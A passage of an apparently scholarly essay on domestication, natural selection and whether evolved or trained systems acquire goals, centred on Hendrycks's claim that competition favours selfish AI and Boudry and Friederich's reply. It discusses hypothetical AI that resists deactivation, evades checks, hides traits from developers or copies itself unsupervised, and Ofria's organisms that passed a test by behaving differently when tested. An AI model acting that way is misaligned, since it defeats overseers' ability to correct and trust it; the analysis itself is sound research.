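Later research into the foxes' ancestry weakened that evidence. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes to eastern Canada. Farmers on Prince Edward Island had bred their ancestors for fine fur, and had necessarily favoured foxes that would reproduce in captivity (*Fear and Foxes*). By 1959 the stock had spent about 50 years on farms. According to these critics, some of the experiment's supposed effects predated it (Science News, *Russian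 foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*). Lord and colleagues also concluded that biologists had exaggerated how common the syndrome is among domestic animals.

A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but objects that the critics' criteria for the syndrome are so strict that they exclude features found in nearly all domestic animals. Researchers also repeated the experiment with wild-caught rats, selecting only for tameness, and again found changes in behaviour and physiology that they had not selected for. This result makes it harder to attribute all the foxes' changes to their past, though the cause of the syndrome remains in dispute.

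None of this casts much doubt on the change in the foxes' behaviour. But Belyaev's foxes came from a population that had already lost some of its fear of people, which rules out the popular story that he turned wild animals into pets in a few years.

### What breeding did to motives

Foxes were already capable of fear, play and attachment before Belyaev's team began selecting them, and breeding changed how strong these were and what triggered them. Researchers usually define tameness as less fear and less aggression, and the tame foxes had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol (*Being a Dog*). Once a fox no longer panics when someone approaches, it can direct towards people the interest it would otherwise show in other foxes. Domestic animals also tend to keep juvenile behaviour as adults, so the tame foxes' whining and tail-wagging may be what cubs do with their parents.

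Domestication leaves some drives largely intact. Boudry (2025, also published as *The Selfish Machine*) points out that cattle, sheep and pigs still struggle when someone tries to kill them, even though people have bred them to be docile for thousands of years. He contrasts them with a cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that wants to be eaten, tells diners so and recommends its best cuts.

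Real breeders have had little reason to produce such a cow. A heifer has to avoid ditches, dogs and bad weather until she is old enough to calve, so even on a farm, animals that look after themselves leave more offspring. Farmers needed cattle to be calm in the yard, which meant breeding them to be less afraid of people, but not less afraid of injury. Cattle inherited their will to live from wild ancestors, and it continued to help them leave offspring on farms, so they don't show that anything shaped by selection must keep a will to live.

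### How close breeding comes to textbook natural selection

Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* proposes a way to grade such cases. Very different processes meet Lewontin's minimum conditions of variation, heredity and differential fitness, so Godfrey-Smith compares processes along several dimensions, according to how closely they resemble the textbook case. One dimension is how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in an organism make small differences to its success. A third is how much success depends on the organism's own features rather than on luck or location.

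In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich use these Darwinian spaces to compare animals with AI systems. Populations such as wild foxes are near one corner. Marginal cases are further out, such as empires, which grow at one another's expense but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating. Boudry and Friederich also add a dimension to Godfrey-Smith's, whether intelligent agents direct the process, and they think it matters most for AI.

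| | Wild foxes | Belyaev's foxes | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | From two parents | From two parents | From earlier versions, and from rivals' methods |
| New variation | Mostly small and unplanned | Mostly small and unplanned | Often large and planned |
| Basis of success | Mostly the fox's own traits | Mostly the fox's own traits | The system's traits, but also its price and its owner's reach |
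| Who chooses what reproduces | Nobody | Breeders | Developers, customers and regulators |

Breeding is close to the textbook case in all but the last of the four respects. AI development is further from it in all four, so comparing AI systems with domestic animals is also imperfect.

Boudry and Friederich think natural selection among AI systems is weakened because developers borrow freely from one another, which mixes lineages. In biology, mixing can instead strengthen selection. Bacteria of different species exchange genes for antibiotic resistance, which then spread faster than they would by descent alone. But when one AI company copies another's training method, the method spreads without the system it came from, so the copying does nothing to favour systems that preserve themselves.

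### The argument that selection will make AI selfish

Boudry and Friederich are answering an argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks first shows that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Systems differ from one another. New ones resemble older ones because developers modify earlier versions, reuse their data and designs, or train one system to imitate another. People also copy some systems far more than others.

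This part of the argument is sound, but web browsers and toasters also meet the conditions. His prediction of what selection will favour is controversial. He imagines companies that give AI agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. That agent has more options, so it will usually do better, and competitors have to match it or lose business. Another company stops checking its agent's work after a year in which it needed no correction. In this scenario, agents that gain influence and avoid deactivation achieve more, so people adopt more of them.

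Suppose a dishonest deal earns an extra 10 and carries a 1 in 50 chance of a penalty of 300. The expected penalty is 6, so cheating gains 4 on average. If the chance of a penalty is 1 in 20, the expected penalty is 15 and cheating loses 5 on average. An unscrupulous agent that cheats only when it expects to profit will beat an honest agent in the first case and behave exactly like it in the second. Profit alone therefore never favours the honest agent, though the honest agent can still win if customers prefer honesty and can tell the two apart.

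Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve quickly, because how far evolution goes depends on the number of generations rather than years. Muir's results with hens support this. Most of the improvement in the hens' survival came by the third generation, so strong selection does not need many generations.

Hendrycks's conclusion is less clear than it sounds, because he defines selfishness very broadly, as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends anything. Male lions that kill their rivals' cubs are selfish by this definition, and so, he says, is an AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job. The first spreadsheet programs would also count, because they took over work that bookkeepers did. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, extends the term to an AI that helps people build more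 intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. A system can be selfish in Hendrycks's sense with only an as-if goal, so we can't infer from its selfishness whether it would resist being turned off.

Boudry and Friederich use a narrower definition, under which an AI is selfish if it has its own continued existence as an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want. Competition could easily produce many systems that are selfish in the broad sense without producing any that meet this narrower definition.

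### The argument that people are domesticating AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but say that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through. He begins with the minimal definition, which covers breeding, then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses. They report that he sets this difference aside in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree about biology but think the difference is decisive for predicting which traits will evolve.

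Dogs are Boudry and Friederich's main example. Most breeds descend from animals that people chose for being friendly and obedient, and owners usually kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least do not breed from it. This selection is intense and competitive, but it favours the opposite of selfishness. Biologists commonly call a species domesticated when people control its reproduction, and by that criterion AI systems were domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 produced it by competing with other models in the wild.

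They caution that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI weapons in the same way. Boudry adds that even hostile states would not want weapons that turned on their makers.

This is a good reply to the claim that competition by itself breeds a drive for self-preservation. The dispute then depends on whether people can tell which traits they are selecting. An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide any trait that would count against it. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an AI that was already selfish would have a reason to hide its traits, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to show. They add that a Darwinian version of the objection would need the deception to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

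The charge of circularity applies to an AI that plans its deception, but selection can favour concealment in things that plan nothing. Cuckoo eggs, which Hendrycks mentions, fool other birds although an egg has no intentions. A closer parallel is a form of barnyard grass in rice fields whose seedlings look so much like rice that people weeding by hand tend to miss them. Generations of farmers pulled up the plants they could recognise, and the rest left seed. The farmers had foresight, chose deliberately and wanted the weed gone, but their choices made it harder to find. Developers who remove every system they catch misbehaving might likewise make misbehaviour harder to find, if their tests catch some kinds more easily than others.

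### What customers can select for

Much of the selection on AI systems comes from customers. Boudry and Friederich recall that Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a particular change in mind, from unconscious selection, in which people just favour the animals they like. Customers who each choose the most useful assistant are doing something closer to unconscious selection. Together they can change what developers build without anyone intending the result.

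Boudry and Friederich reply that markets can favour safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal costs contributed to the company's bankruptcy. They also cite nuclear power, which is now among the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although critics once expected it to become more dangerous as operators cut costs.

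Both examples involve failures that people can see and can blame on someone. A crash is public, and investigators can usually find its cause. Customers would find it much harder to judge whether an assistant would behave differently if nobody were checking it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is more opaque than aircraft, and that its many uses make its failures harder to list in advance. But they note that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding inheritance, although breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. A poisonous potato makes someone ill soon after they eat it, whereas a hidden tendency in an AI system could spread to millions of copies before the situation arose in which it mattered.

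Customers may also choose things that are bad for them. Hendrycks cites apps that copied TikTok's addictive short videos because users kept watching. Similarly, people might prefer an assistant they had become attached to and be reluctant to let its maker withdraw it. Such an assistant would outlast its rivals without wanting to, much as spaniels spread because people like their ears. Boudry and Friederich consider it pointless to say that a spaniel's genes manipulate its owner, and the same goes for the assistant. But such assistants could still be difficult to switch off.

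A market's score can also leave out the harm done to others, as Muir's hens illustrate. Suppose an AI agent that bargains ruthlessly earns its owner 10 and costs eight other firms 3 each. Each of the nine firms gains by getting one, whatever the others do, but if they all get one, each gains 10 from its own agent and loses 24 to the others. Choosing agents by what they earn for their owners is like choosing the best layer in each cage. Laws that make owners pay for the harm their agents do to others would resemble choosing whole cages, because the harm would then count against the agent.

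A firm that switched to gentler agents while its competitors did not would probably be worse off. Muir told ProSocial World about a company that bred pigs in groups, as he had bred hens, and found that their welfare quickly improved. New owners got rid of these pigs, calling them "a bunch of pacifists" who lost every fight when farmers mixed them with other pigs.

Because of these problems, Hendrycks has a good case that competition can favour harmful behaviour even when people do all the choosing. The problems do not show that competition will favour systems that value their own survival. For that to happen, a system's efforts to survive would have to affect how many copies of it are made. While people control the copying, they are likely to make fewer copies of a system if they notice it trying to survive.

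### If AI systems controlled their own copying

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people lost that control. When animals go feral, escaping and breeding on their own, natural selection acts on them again. AI systems would be in the same position if they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich would expect such systems, after many generations, to seek dominance and resist being turned off. Boudry says in his 2025 essay that the work led him to take evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich came to worry less about them but still worries about other risks from AI.

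They doubt that even feral systems would remain under blind selection for long. Very intelligent systems could plan their own successors, and would seem to have little reason to leave the matter to chance. This is plausible for a single system with no rivals. If there were many, each could plan its own copies carefully, but none would have planned which copies ended up with most of the computers, just as competition eliminates many companies even though they plan.

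Control over reproduction can also weaken gradually. Boudry and Friederich regard house cats as only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Hendrycks describes how AI systems could similarly help produce their successors, by designing them and generating their training data. If people only approved each release, their control would resemble that of a cat owner who decides which kittens to keep but doesn't choose the father.

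## Whether simulated evolution produces goals

A simulation makes it easy to vary how much control people have over reproduction, which is hard to do with cats or AI companies. A programmer can score every simulated creature and pick the parents, as a breeder does, or write the rules of a small world, put in some programs and leave it running. Both kinds of experiment have produced creatures that behave as if they had goals. The programmer can also stop the simulation and read the full contents of any creature, which biologists cannot do with a frog.

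### Score, select, copy, mutate

Suppose a programmer uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeats a short cycle, to produce a controller for a two-legged robot. The controller is a neural network, a set of connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine how the robot moves its legs in response to its sensors.

1. Start with 100 networks that have random weights.
2. Score each network by letting it control a simulated robot for a minute and measuring how far the robot gets.
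3. Select the ten best networks.
4. Make ten copies of each.
5. Mutate the copies by changing a few weights at random, then go back to step 2.

Most of the first robots fall over at once, but some fall further forwards than others, and selection can start from that difference. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* explains that the method needs a lot of computation because the changes are random and a network often gets worse before it gets better. Some newer versions make the changes less random. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to computer programs, and automatic tests still score the results.

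The programmer's code measures the distance in step 2, but the networks never receive it. A network might move its robot furthest by swinging the legs in a steady rhythm, without containing anything that stands for distance. The robot would have the as-if goal of getting far from the start, but nothing in the cycle requires a represented goal. To get closer to one, researchers have let evolution shape what a creature itself treats as good or bad.

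### Creatures that inherit a sense of good and bad

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman asked whether creatures could learn if natural selection were their only feedback. Ackley explains in "Artificial Evolution", a chapter of the journalist Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, that he wanted the "dumbest, least informative teacher" possible and chose death.

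The simulated world contained plants to eat, predators, walls, and trees to hide in. Creatures died if they ran out of energy or health. The designers didn't score the creatures, but they wrote the rules about food and injury, and those rules largely determined which creatures did well.

Each creature had two neural networks. Its action network chose its movements, starting from inherited weights that changed as it learned. Its evaluation network rated how good its situation was, using inherited weights that never changed. If a creature rated its situation at 0.4, stepped towards a plant, and then rated its situation at 0.6, the rise made it more likely to step towards plants in future. A mutant that gave high ratings to predators would learn to approach them just as efficiently, and would soon die.

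Ackley and Littman found that populations that both learned and evolved were more successful than populations that did only one. The evaluation network is closer to a goal than a reflex is, because it determines what the creature will learn to do. But like a taste, it rates only the creature's current situation and doesn't represent a future one.

Ackley and Littman also ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit. Early members had to learn behaviour that was inborn in later generations, a change biologists call the Baldwin effect. A creature that approaches plants from birth loses little if its evaluation network is wrong about plants, so harmful mutations in that network can build up. Ackley and Littman called this shielding. An evolved sense of what is good can therefore decay once reflexes produce the same behaviour.

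The original paper omitted many of its settings, including the learning rates, and reported no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of creature. Each trial ended after 2,000 steps or when the last creature died. They also tried creatures that ran on short lists of adjustable rules instead of neural networks. The table shows how many steps the average population lasted.

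| | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

Creatures that both evolved and learned again did best. But with neural networks, most of the benefit came from learning. Creatures that only evolved did slightly worse than creatures that wandered at random, which lasted 864 steps. Switching from networks to rules made more difference than adding evolution to learning.

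These trials lasted 2,000 steps, which was probably too short to show what evolved evaluations can do. Selection had little time to improve anything the creatures inherited. Kelly reports that the most successful individuals in Ackley's world lived for 25,000 steps, more than twelve times the length of a trial.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that inner rewards that match fitness exactly can be a poor design, although one might expect selection to produce them given unlimited time. Their agents used reinforcement learning, and the experimenters could choose any reward for them. Each agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking added nothing to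 fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a 1 in 10 chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards rather than simulating generations, and recorded how much fitness agents with each reward gained in a life of 75,000 steps. Many rewards led to more fitness than any reward that depended only on hunger, and all of these penalized thirst. The best one gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, so thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by a further 0.04. Agents penalized too heavily for thirst also did badly, because they kept themselves supplied with water but ate too little.

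An agent with unlimited time could learn from hunger alone that drinking now makes it possible to eat later. The penalty reduces how much the agent has to learn, because the agent receives it immediately. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the world, and a faster learner would need less help from the penalty.

In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. But the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps, half of each agent's life. The best of about 54,000 rewards penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half-open than when it was closed. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they could exploit the food as soon as it arrived. Agents whose reward depended only on hunger had to start learning then.

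Opening empty boxes is a clear example of a proxy goal. It brings the agent no fitness at the time, but the agent does it because doing so yields reward. Singh and colleagues compare this with curiosity and play in animals. Caring about something other than fitness may be what serves a creature's fitness best, so it doesn't show that selection has worked badly.

The agents' rewards stayed the same throughout their lives. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a later simulation in which rewards could change with circumstances. Its population gave up a behaviour that brought rewards at first but eventually did harm.

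### Perfect scores from different brains

Singh and colleagues knew their agents' rewards because they had written them. When evolution builds the whole brain, it is harder to tell whether anything in it counts as a goal. Albantakis (2017) studies this question in *A Tale of Two Animats* using "animats", simulated creatures with brains small enough to list every possible state.

Blocks drift left or right as they fall, one at a time, towards an animat, a simulated animal that can move sideways. Its score is the number of size 1 blocks it catches plus the number of size 3 blocks it avoids. Its brain has at most eight elements, each either on or off: two sensors, two motors and four in between. The experimenters evolved 50 separate populations for 60,000 generations, starting from brains with no connections. Thirteen populations produced animats with perfect scores.

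A perfect animat catches small blocks and avoids large ones, which is exactly the rule by which the experimenters selected it. Someone watching would naturally say that it is trying to do this, but Albantakis doubts that this description matches anything in the animat. In a similar task, larger animats with ten elements between sensors and motors held only about 0.6 bits of information about the blocks beyond what their sensors were currently showing, less than a single yes-or-no answer can carry. This measurement shows that an outsider could read the information from the brain, but not that the brain uses it.

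The perfect animats' brains also differed in structure. In seven of the thirteen populations, signals travelled one way, from the sensors through the brain to the motors. In the other six, some elements also affected one another in loops. Albantakis argues that only a brain with loops forms a single thing, separate from its surroundings, that could have goals of its own. In her view, a one-way brain is a cascade of switches, and any boundary we draw around it is arbitrary. She takes this criterion from integrated information theory, a controversial theory of consciousness. The theory's measure of how much a system's parts constrain one another is always zero for a one-way network.

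Critics of that theory can reply that if two brains respond identically to every block, it is hard to see what the loops add, apart from saving some parts. Albantakis agrees that, with enough elements, a one-way network could perform any task. She found that loops were more common when the task was harder and required more memory, which shows that they are useful but not that they make goals possible. She doesn't claim that the animats with loops have goals, and she thinks real goals would require a vast number of mechanisms.

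Part of her argument doesn't depend on this theory. The score covered only blocks of sizes 1 and 3, so it didn't specify what an animat should do with a block of size 2. One animat with a perfect score might catch it and another might avoid it. An observer who knew the selection rule and had seen a thousand flawless performances still couldn't predict what a given animat would do, but could find out by examining its wiring.

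### Meeting the test and missing the point

Designers can also be wrong about what their own worlds favour. Kelly describes how Ackley edited the genes of some well-adapted creatures so that they would exploit resources they had overlooked. The edited creatures did better individually than any before them, but their populations were always smaller. Ackley thought they might not last 300 generations.

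*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many other researchers, includes a case that shows how evolution can satisfy a designer's test while defeating its purpose. Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms, which were programs that could copy themselves. By performing simple tasks on numbers they were given, they could earn extra processor time and so copy themselves faster. For one experiment, he wanted to stop them from getting any faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, his software measured how fast it copied itself in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

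Copying speeds levelled off for a while and then started rising again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they appeared harmless in the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else. When he made the test numbers as random as the ordinary ones, organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had about an even chance of passing the test, and could then speed up. He finally solved the problem by monitoring copying speeds in the main population.

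Selection had favoured programs that escaped detection, just as it had favoured barnyard grass that looks like rice. Nothing in these programs represented Ofria or his test, though an observer who saw only their final behaviour might easily think they had planned to deceive him.

### Worlds without a score

Ofria's organisms follow a tradition that began with Tierra, a program the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991. Ray wanted evolution without a target, so he wrote no fitness function. He wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself, put it in computer memory and let the copies accumulate, with occasional random errors. The programs took turns using the processor. When the memory was nearly full, Tierra deleted programs to make room, usually the oldest first, though programs that made errors were deleted sooner. A program that copied itself quickly therefore left more copies before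 it was deleted.

Shorter programs soon appeared, because they took less time to copy. Some were only 45 instructions long and lacked the instructions for copying, so they ran those of longer programs nearby, much as short RNAs in the later Qβ experiments used an enzyme that longer ones supplied. These parasites declined when they became so common that hosts were scarce. Some hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites, and others evolved to capture the parasites' processor time and use it to copy themselves. Ray had written none of these strategies, but the parasites could exist only because he had allowed programs to run their neighbours' instructions but not to overwrite them.

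Ray still had to supply the first self-copying program. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues instead filled a computer's memory with about 131,000 strings of 64 random bytes, most of which did nothing when run as programs. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program for a limited time and separated the halves. A program could alter itself and its partner while it ran.

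Little happened for a long time. Then, in about 40% of runs, a string arose that copied itself over its partner, and its descendants rapidly took over the memory. This happened even when the experimenters switched off random mutation, because the strings kept rewriting one another. The experimenters had not defined success, and there was no selection among replicators at first because nothing was reproducing. Once copying began, the strings that copied themselves best displaced the others. On the selected-effects theory, parts of the strings began to have functions at that point, which the experimenters could have identified from their records.

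Whether self-copying programs arose depended heavily on the programming language. The main one had only ten instructions, two of which copied a byte from one place to another. The team also tried a language with a single, more complicated instruction. Self-copying programs are possible in that language, but the shortest known one was much longer, and none arose in the team's experiments.

A more recent paper, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025), simulates more than 60,000 agents at once on a landscape of over a million grid squares. Each agent has senses and a neural network that controls it, and its offspring inherit a slightly altered copy of the network. The agents receive no reward and don't learn during their lives. They need water, energy and "biomass", the material from which they make offspring. They can attack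 one another and eat what their victims were carrying.

In these worlds, agents with a compass evolved to make long journeys inland for resources. Agents with vision foraged and attacked more effectively than those without it. Bejjani and colleagues found that such behaviours appeared more reliably in large worlds than in small ones, and that some appeared only in large ones.

The agents' networks have no memory and respond only to what the sensors detect at that moment, including how much water the agent is carrying. Yet an agent can leave the sea to collect food and return before it runs out of water, as if it had planned the trip. If the sea is to the south, an agent that heads north when it has plenty of water and south when it has little will go back and forth without representing the sea, the food or the journey. Its water supply takes the place of a memory. The agent has an as-if goal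 of collecting food inland, and the traces of selection in its weights may give functions to parts of its network, but it has nothing like the traveller's goal of reaching Lisbon.

None of these researchers told evolution what to produce, but all of them made choices that affected the outcome.

| | Starting material | What was scarce | Some of the rules people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A working program that copied itself | Memory and processor time | The error rates, the order of deletion, and permission to run a neighbour's code |
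| *Computational Life* | Random bytes | Space in memory | The programming language, and the pairing of strings |
| Bejjani and colleagues | Neural networks with random weights | Water, energy and biomass | The terrain, the senses, and ready-made actions for eating, attacking and reproducing |

Agents in the 2025 simulation have a built-in "reproduce" action, which works whenever they have enough resources, so evolution only has to shape when they use it. In *Computational Life*, reproduction itself had to arise, but the programs live in a world without food, predators or distance. So far, simulations that assume less about their creatures have shown simpler behaviour.

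### Searches with a pass mark

Some researchers want the variety of natural evolution without simulating a whole ecology, partly because selecting for a high score can lead a search into a dead end. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. When they selected the robots that ended up closest to the exit in a straight line, only 3 of 40 runs produced a robot that got out. Many robots presumably went straight towards the exit and got stuck behind a wall. When the experimenters instead selected the robots whose behaviour differed most from that of the others, a method called novelty search, 39 of 40 runs succeeded.

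The robots that got out in those 39 runs descended from robots selected for being unusual, not for approaching the exit. On the selected-effects theory, nothing in them had the function of reaching the exit, although the experimenters hoped they would reach it. If we saw such a robot go round every obstacle and leave the maze, we would probably still say that leaving was its goal. This is a small version of the problem with Swampman, whose behaviour also looked purposeful without the right history.

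Novelty is still a score, however, because the program ranks robots by how unusual they are. A minimal criterion removes the ranking by letting every candidate that passes some test reproduce, with no advantage for doing better than necessary. In 2017, Jonathan Brant and Stanley used this idea to evolve mazes and robots together. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. Neither rule required difficult mazes, but the mazes became larger and more complicated, and robots evolved that could solve them.

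Some simulations attempt open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of things instead of settling on one solution. Tierra didn't achieve it, since its runs eventually stopped producing much that was new. POET, a 2019 program by Stanley and three colleagues, evolves obstacle courses along with two-legged robots and sometimes moves robots between courses. Quanta Magazine describes a robot that crossed flat ground by dragging one knee. It was moved to a course with tree stumps, where it had to walk upright, and was much faster when it returned to the flat course. Evolution on the flat course alone might never have produced that improvement.

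Hamidi and Deacon argue that minimal criteria resemble life more closely than scores do. They say an organism has to be good enough to survive and reproduce, and there is no single scale for comparing grass with grasshoppers. They conclude that evolution as a whole maximises no objective, although selection does improve organisms within a particular way of life. Their argument seems right for comparisons between species but less apt within a species, because plants that all meet the minimal criterion of leaving offspring can still differ in how many they leave.

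A designer still influences what evolves when selection uses a minimal criterion, or pass mark, instead of a score. Brant and Stanley required robots to solve a maze. If they had required robots to avoid the exit, different robots would have evolved. A minimal criterion specifies less of the result than a score does, so it leaves more room for goals that nobody chose and gives people less assurance that they will like those goals.

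### Van Hateren's dilemma

In *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (2015), van Hateren argues that it may be impossible to evolve machines that have goals of their own and also serve ours. He builds on his earlier claim that real goals begin when an organism estimates its own fitness and acts on the estimate.

One option is to build machines that evolve much as organisms do. They would gather their own materials and energy, reproduce by themselves, estimate how well they were doing and vary more when they were doing badly. Van Hateren thinks these machines would have goals of their own. But their ultimate goal would be to reproduce, which is unconnected to human purposes. In good conditions their numbers would grow exponentially, and they would compete with people for resources. He considers this a compelling reason not to build them.

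The other option is for people to choose what counts as success. Van Hateren cites an experiment in which researchers evolved robots to move quickly, and the faster designs left more descendants. This works, but he thinks such robots have goals only in a "parasitic" sense, because the goals depend on what people want from the robots. A bacterium's descendants can give up swimming if another way of life lets them reproduce faster, but the robots' descendants cannot give up speed, because people would stop copying them.

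Van Hateren also considers a compromise in which designers replace the robot's estimate of its fitness with an estimate of its speed, so that slow robots vary more and fast ones less. Successful robots would still have to multiply. If people did the copying, the robots' goals would again depend on people. If the robots copied themselves, any whose estimate had shifted from speed towards whatever helped them reproduce would leave more copies, and over generations the estimate of speed would become an estimate of reproductive success. He expects this to happen faster in intelligent agents, because they constantly revise their lesser goals. He sees no way to prevent it unless designers can isolate the estimate from the rest of the agent.

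The last part of this argument is plausible for machines that copy themselves without supervision, but he goes too far in saying that the change would happen "inevitably". As with Berglas's paperclip makers, a goal that barely hinders copying could last for thousands of generations. Shielding suggests another possible outcome, in which a robot moves fast by reflex and errors accumulate in its estimate of speed until the estimate no longer represents anything in particular.

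It is more doubtful that a creature's goals are its own only if they are part of an estimate of its fitness. The traveller's goal of reaching Lisbon seems to be her own whether or not the trip affects how many children she will have. Van Hateren would say that all her goals serve her inner estimate of fitness, and that the estimate can be wrong. But if the estimate can be wrong enough to include using contraception and giving away her money, calling it an estimate of fitness adds little to saying that she cares about these things.

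Without that claim, the dilemma is less severe, because a creature's goals can be its own even if someone else controls its reproduction. People have controlled the breeding of sheepdogs for centuries, yet a sheepdog's eagerness to herd seems to belong to the dog as much as its hunger does. Van Hateren accepts in a footnote that animal husbandry shows people can control how other creatures reproduce and make them serve human goals. He doubts that this would work with machines intelligent enough to reason in symbols as people do. He thinks that controlling them this way would presumably be unethical, and that they would resist and might sabotage the goals people gave them.

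## Whether training gives AI systems goals of their own

Developers make today's language models mostly by training a single network, changing its weights little by little until it performs well. They do not breed a population, as the researchers in the last section did with simulated creatures. A network in training leaves no offspring and does not need to keep itself alive, so it is not obvious that training could give it goals the way selection gave organisms theirs.

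### How training changes a network

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes how AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories:

1. The network receives a picture, of a panda for instance.
2. It assigns a probability to each category.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the correct label.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the correct label would get a higher probability, then moves on to another picture.

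This is called supervised learning, and the adjustment in step 4 uses gradient descent. The program calculates, for all the weights at once, whether slightly increasing each one would raise or lower the error, then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Say the network gives "panda" a probability of 20%. If adding 0.01 to one weight would raise this to 21%, and adding 0.01 to another would lower it to 18%, the program increases the first and decreases the second by twice as much. Unlike an evolutionary algorithm, gradient descent works out which changes will reduce the error before making them, and it needs only one copy of the network.

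Reinforcement learning supplies no correct answers, and instead strengthens actions that led to high rewards. Butlin's example is a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games, with changes in the game score as its reward. It used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the total reward that will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. After each action, the program corrects the estimate by part of this error:

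error = *R* + γ*Q*′ − *Q*

*R* is the reward just received, *Q* is the old estimate for the action just taken, and *Q*′ is the estimate for the best action now available. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In a simple game, a system can take a coin worth 2 points, which ends the game, or pick up a key worth no points that opens a chest worth 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each correction removes half the error. The first time the system picks up the key, the error is zero, so its estimate for the key doesn't change. It then opens the chest, the error is 10, and its estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so its estimate for the key rises to 2.25. That is more than the coin is worth, so a system that chooses the action with the highest estimate will now take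 the key.

### What training shares with natural selection

In both kinds of training, features last because of their effects. Weights that lead to good outputs stay much as they are, and others change. Heylighen compares this to evolution using the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's phrase "selection by consequences", with reinforced responses corresponding to surviving organisms. The comparison fits reinforcement learning better because the system actually tries out variants. It also agrees with Garson's view that selection within a lifetime can create functions.

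| | Natural selection | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population | One set of weights | Usually one set of weights or estimates |
| Source of variants | Mutation and recombination | None needed | The system tries different actions |
| What success means | Leaving descendants | Matching the correct output | Collecting reward |
| Reproduction | Yes | No | No |
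| Competition for resources | Usually | No | Only if the task includes it |
| Dependence on survival | Yes | No | Only if the task includes it |

In a game where the player's character can die, a system trained by reinforcement learning will learn to keep the character alive, because dead characters score no points. Nothing in this training rewards keeping the program itself running, so a disposition to do that would grow stronger only if it happened to raise the score.

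### Butlin's case for goals from reinforcement learning

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning gives rise to goals and that supervised learning does not. He begins with Dretske's theory of action, on which a creature acts when it has learned to respond to something around it through an inner state that indicates that thing. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. AlexNet also meets it, because it learned to output "panda" when it was in a state that pictures of pandas produce. But Butlin finds it implausible that AlexNet pursues anything, even though it has a function, as a heart does.

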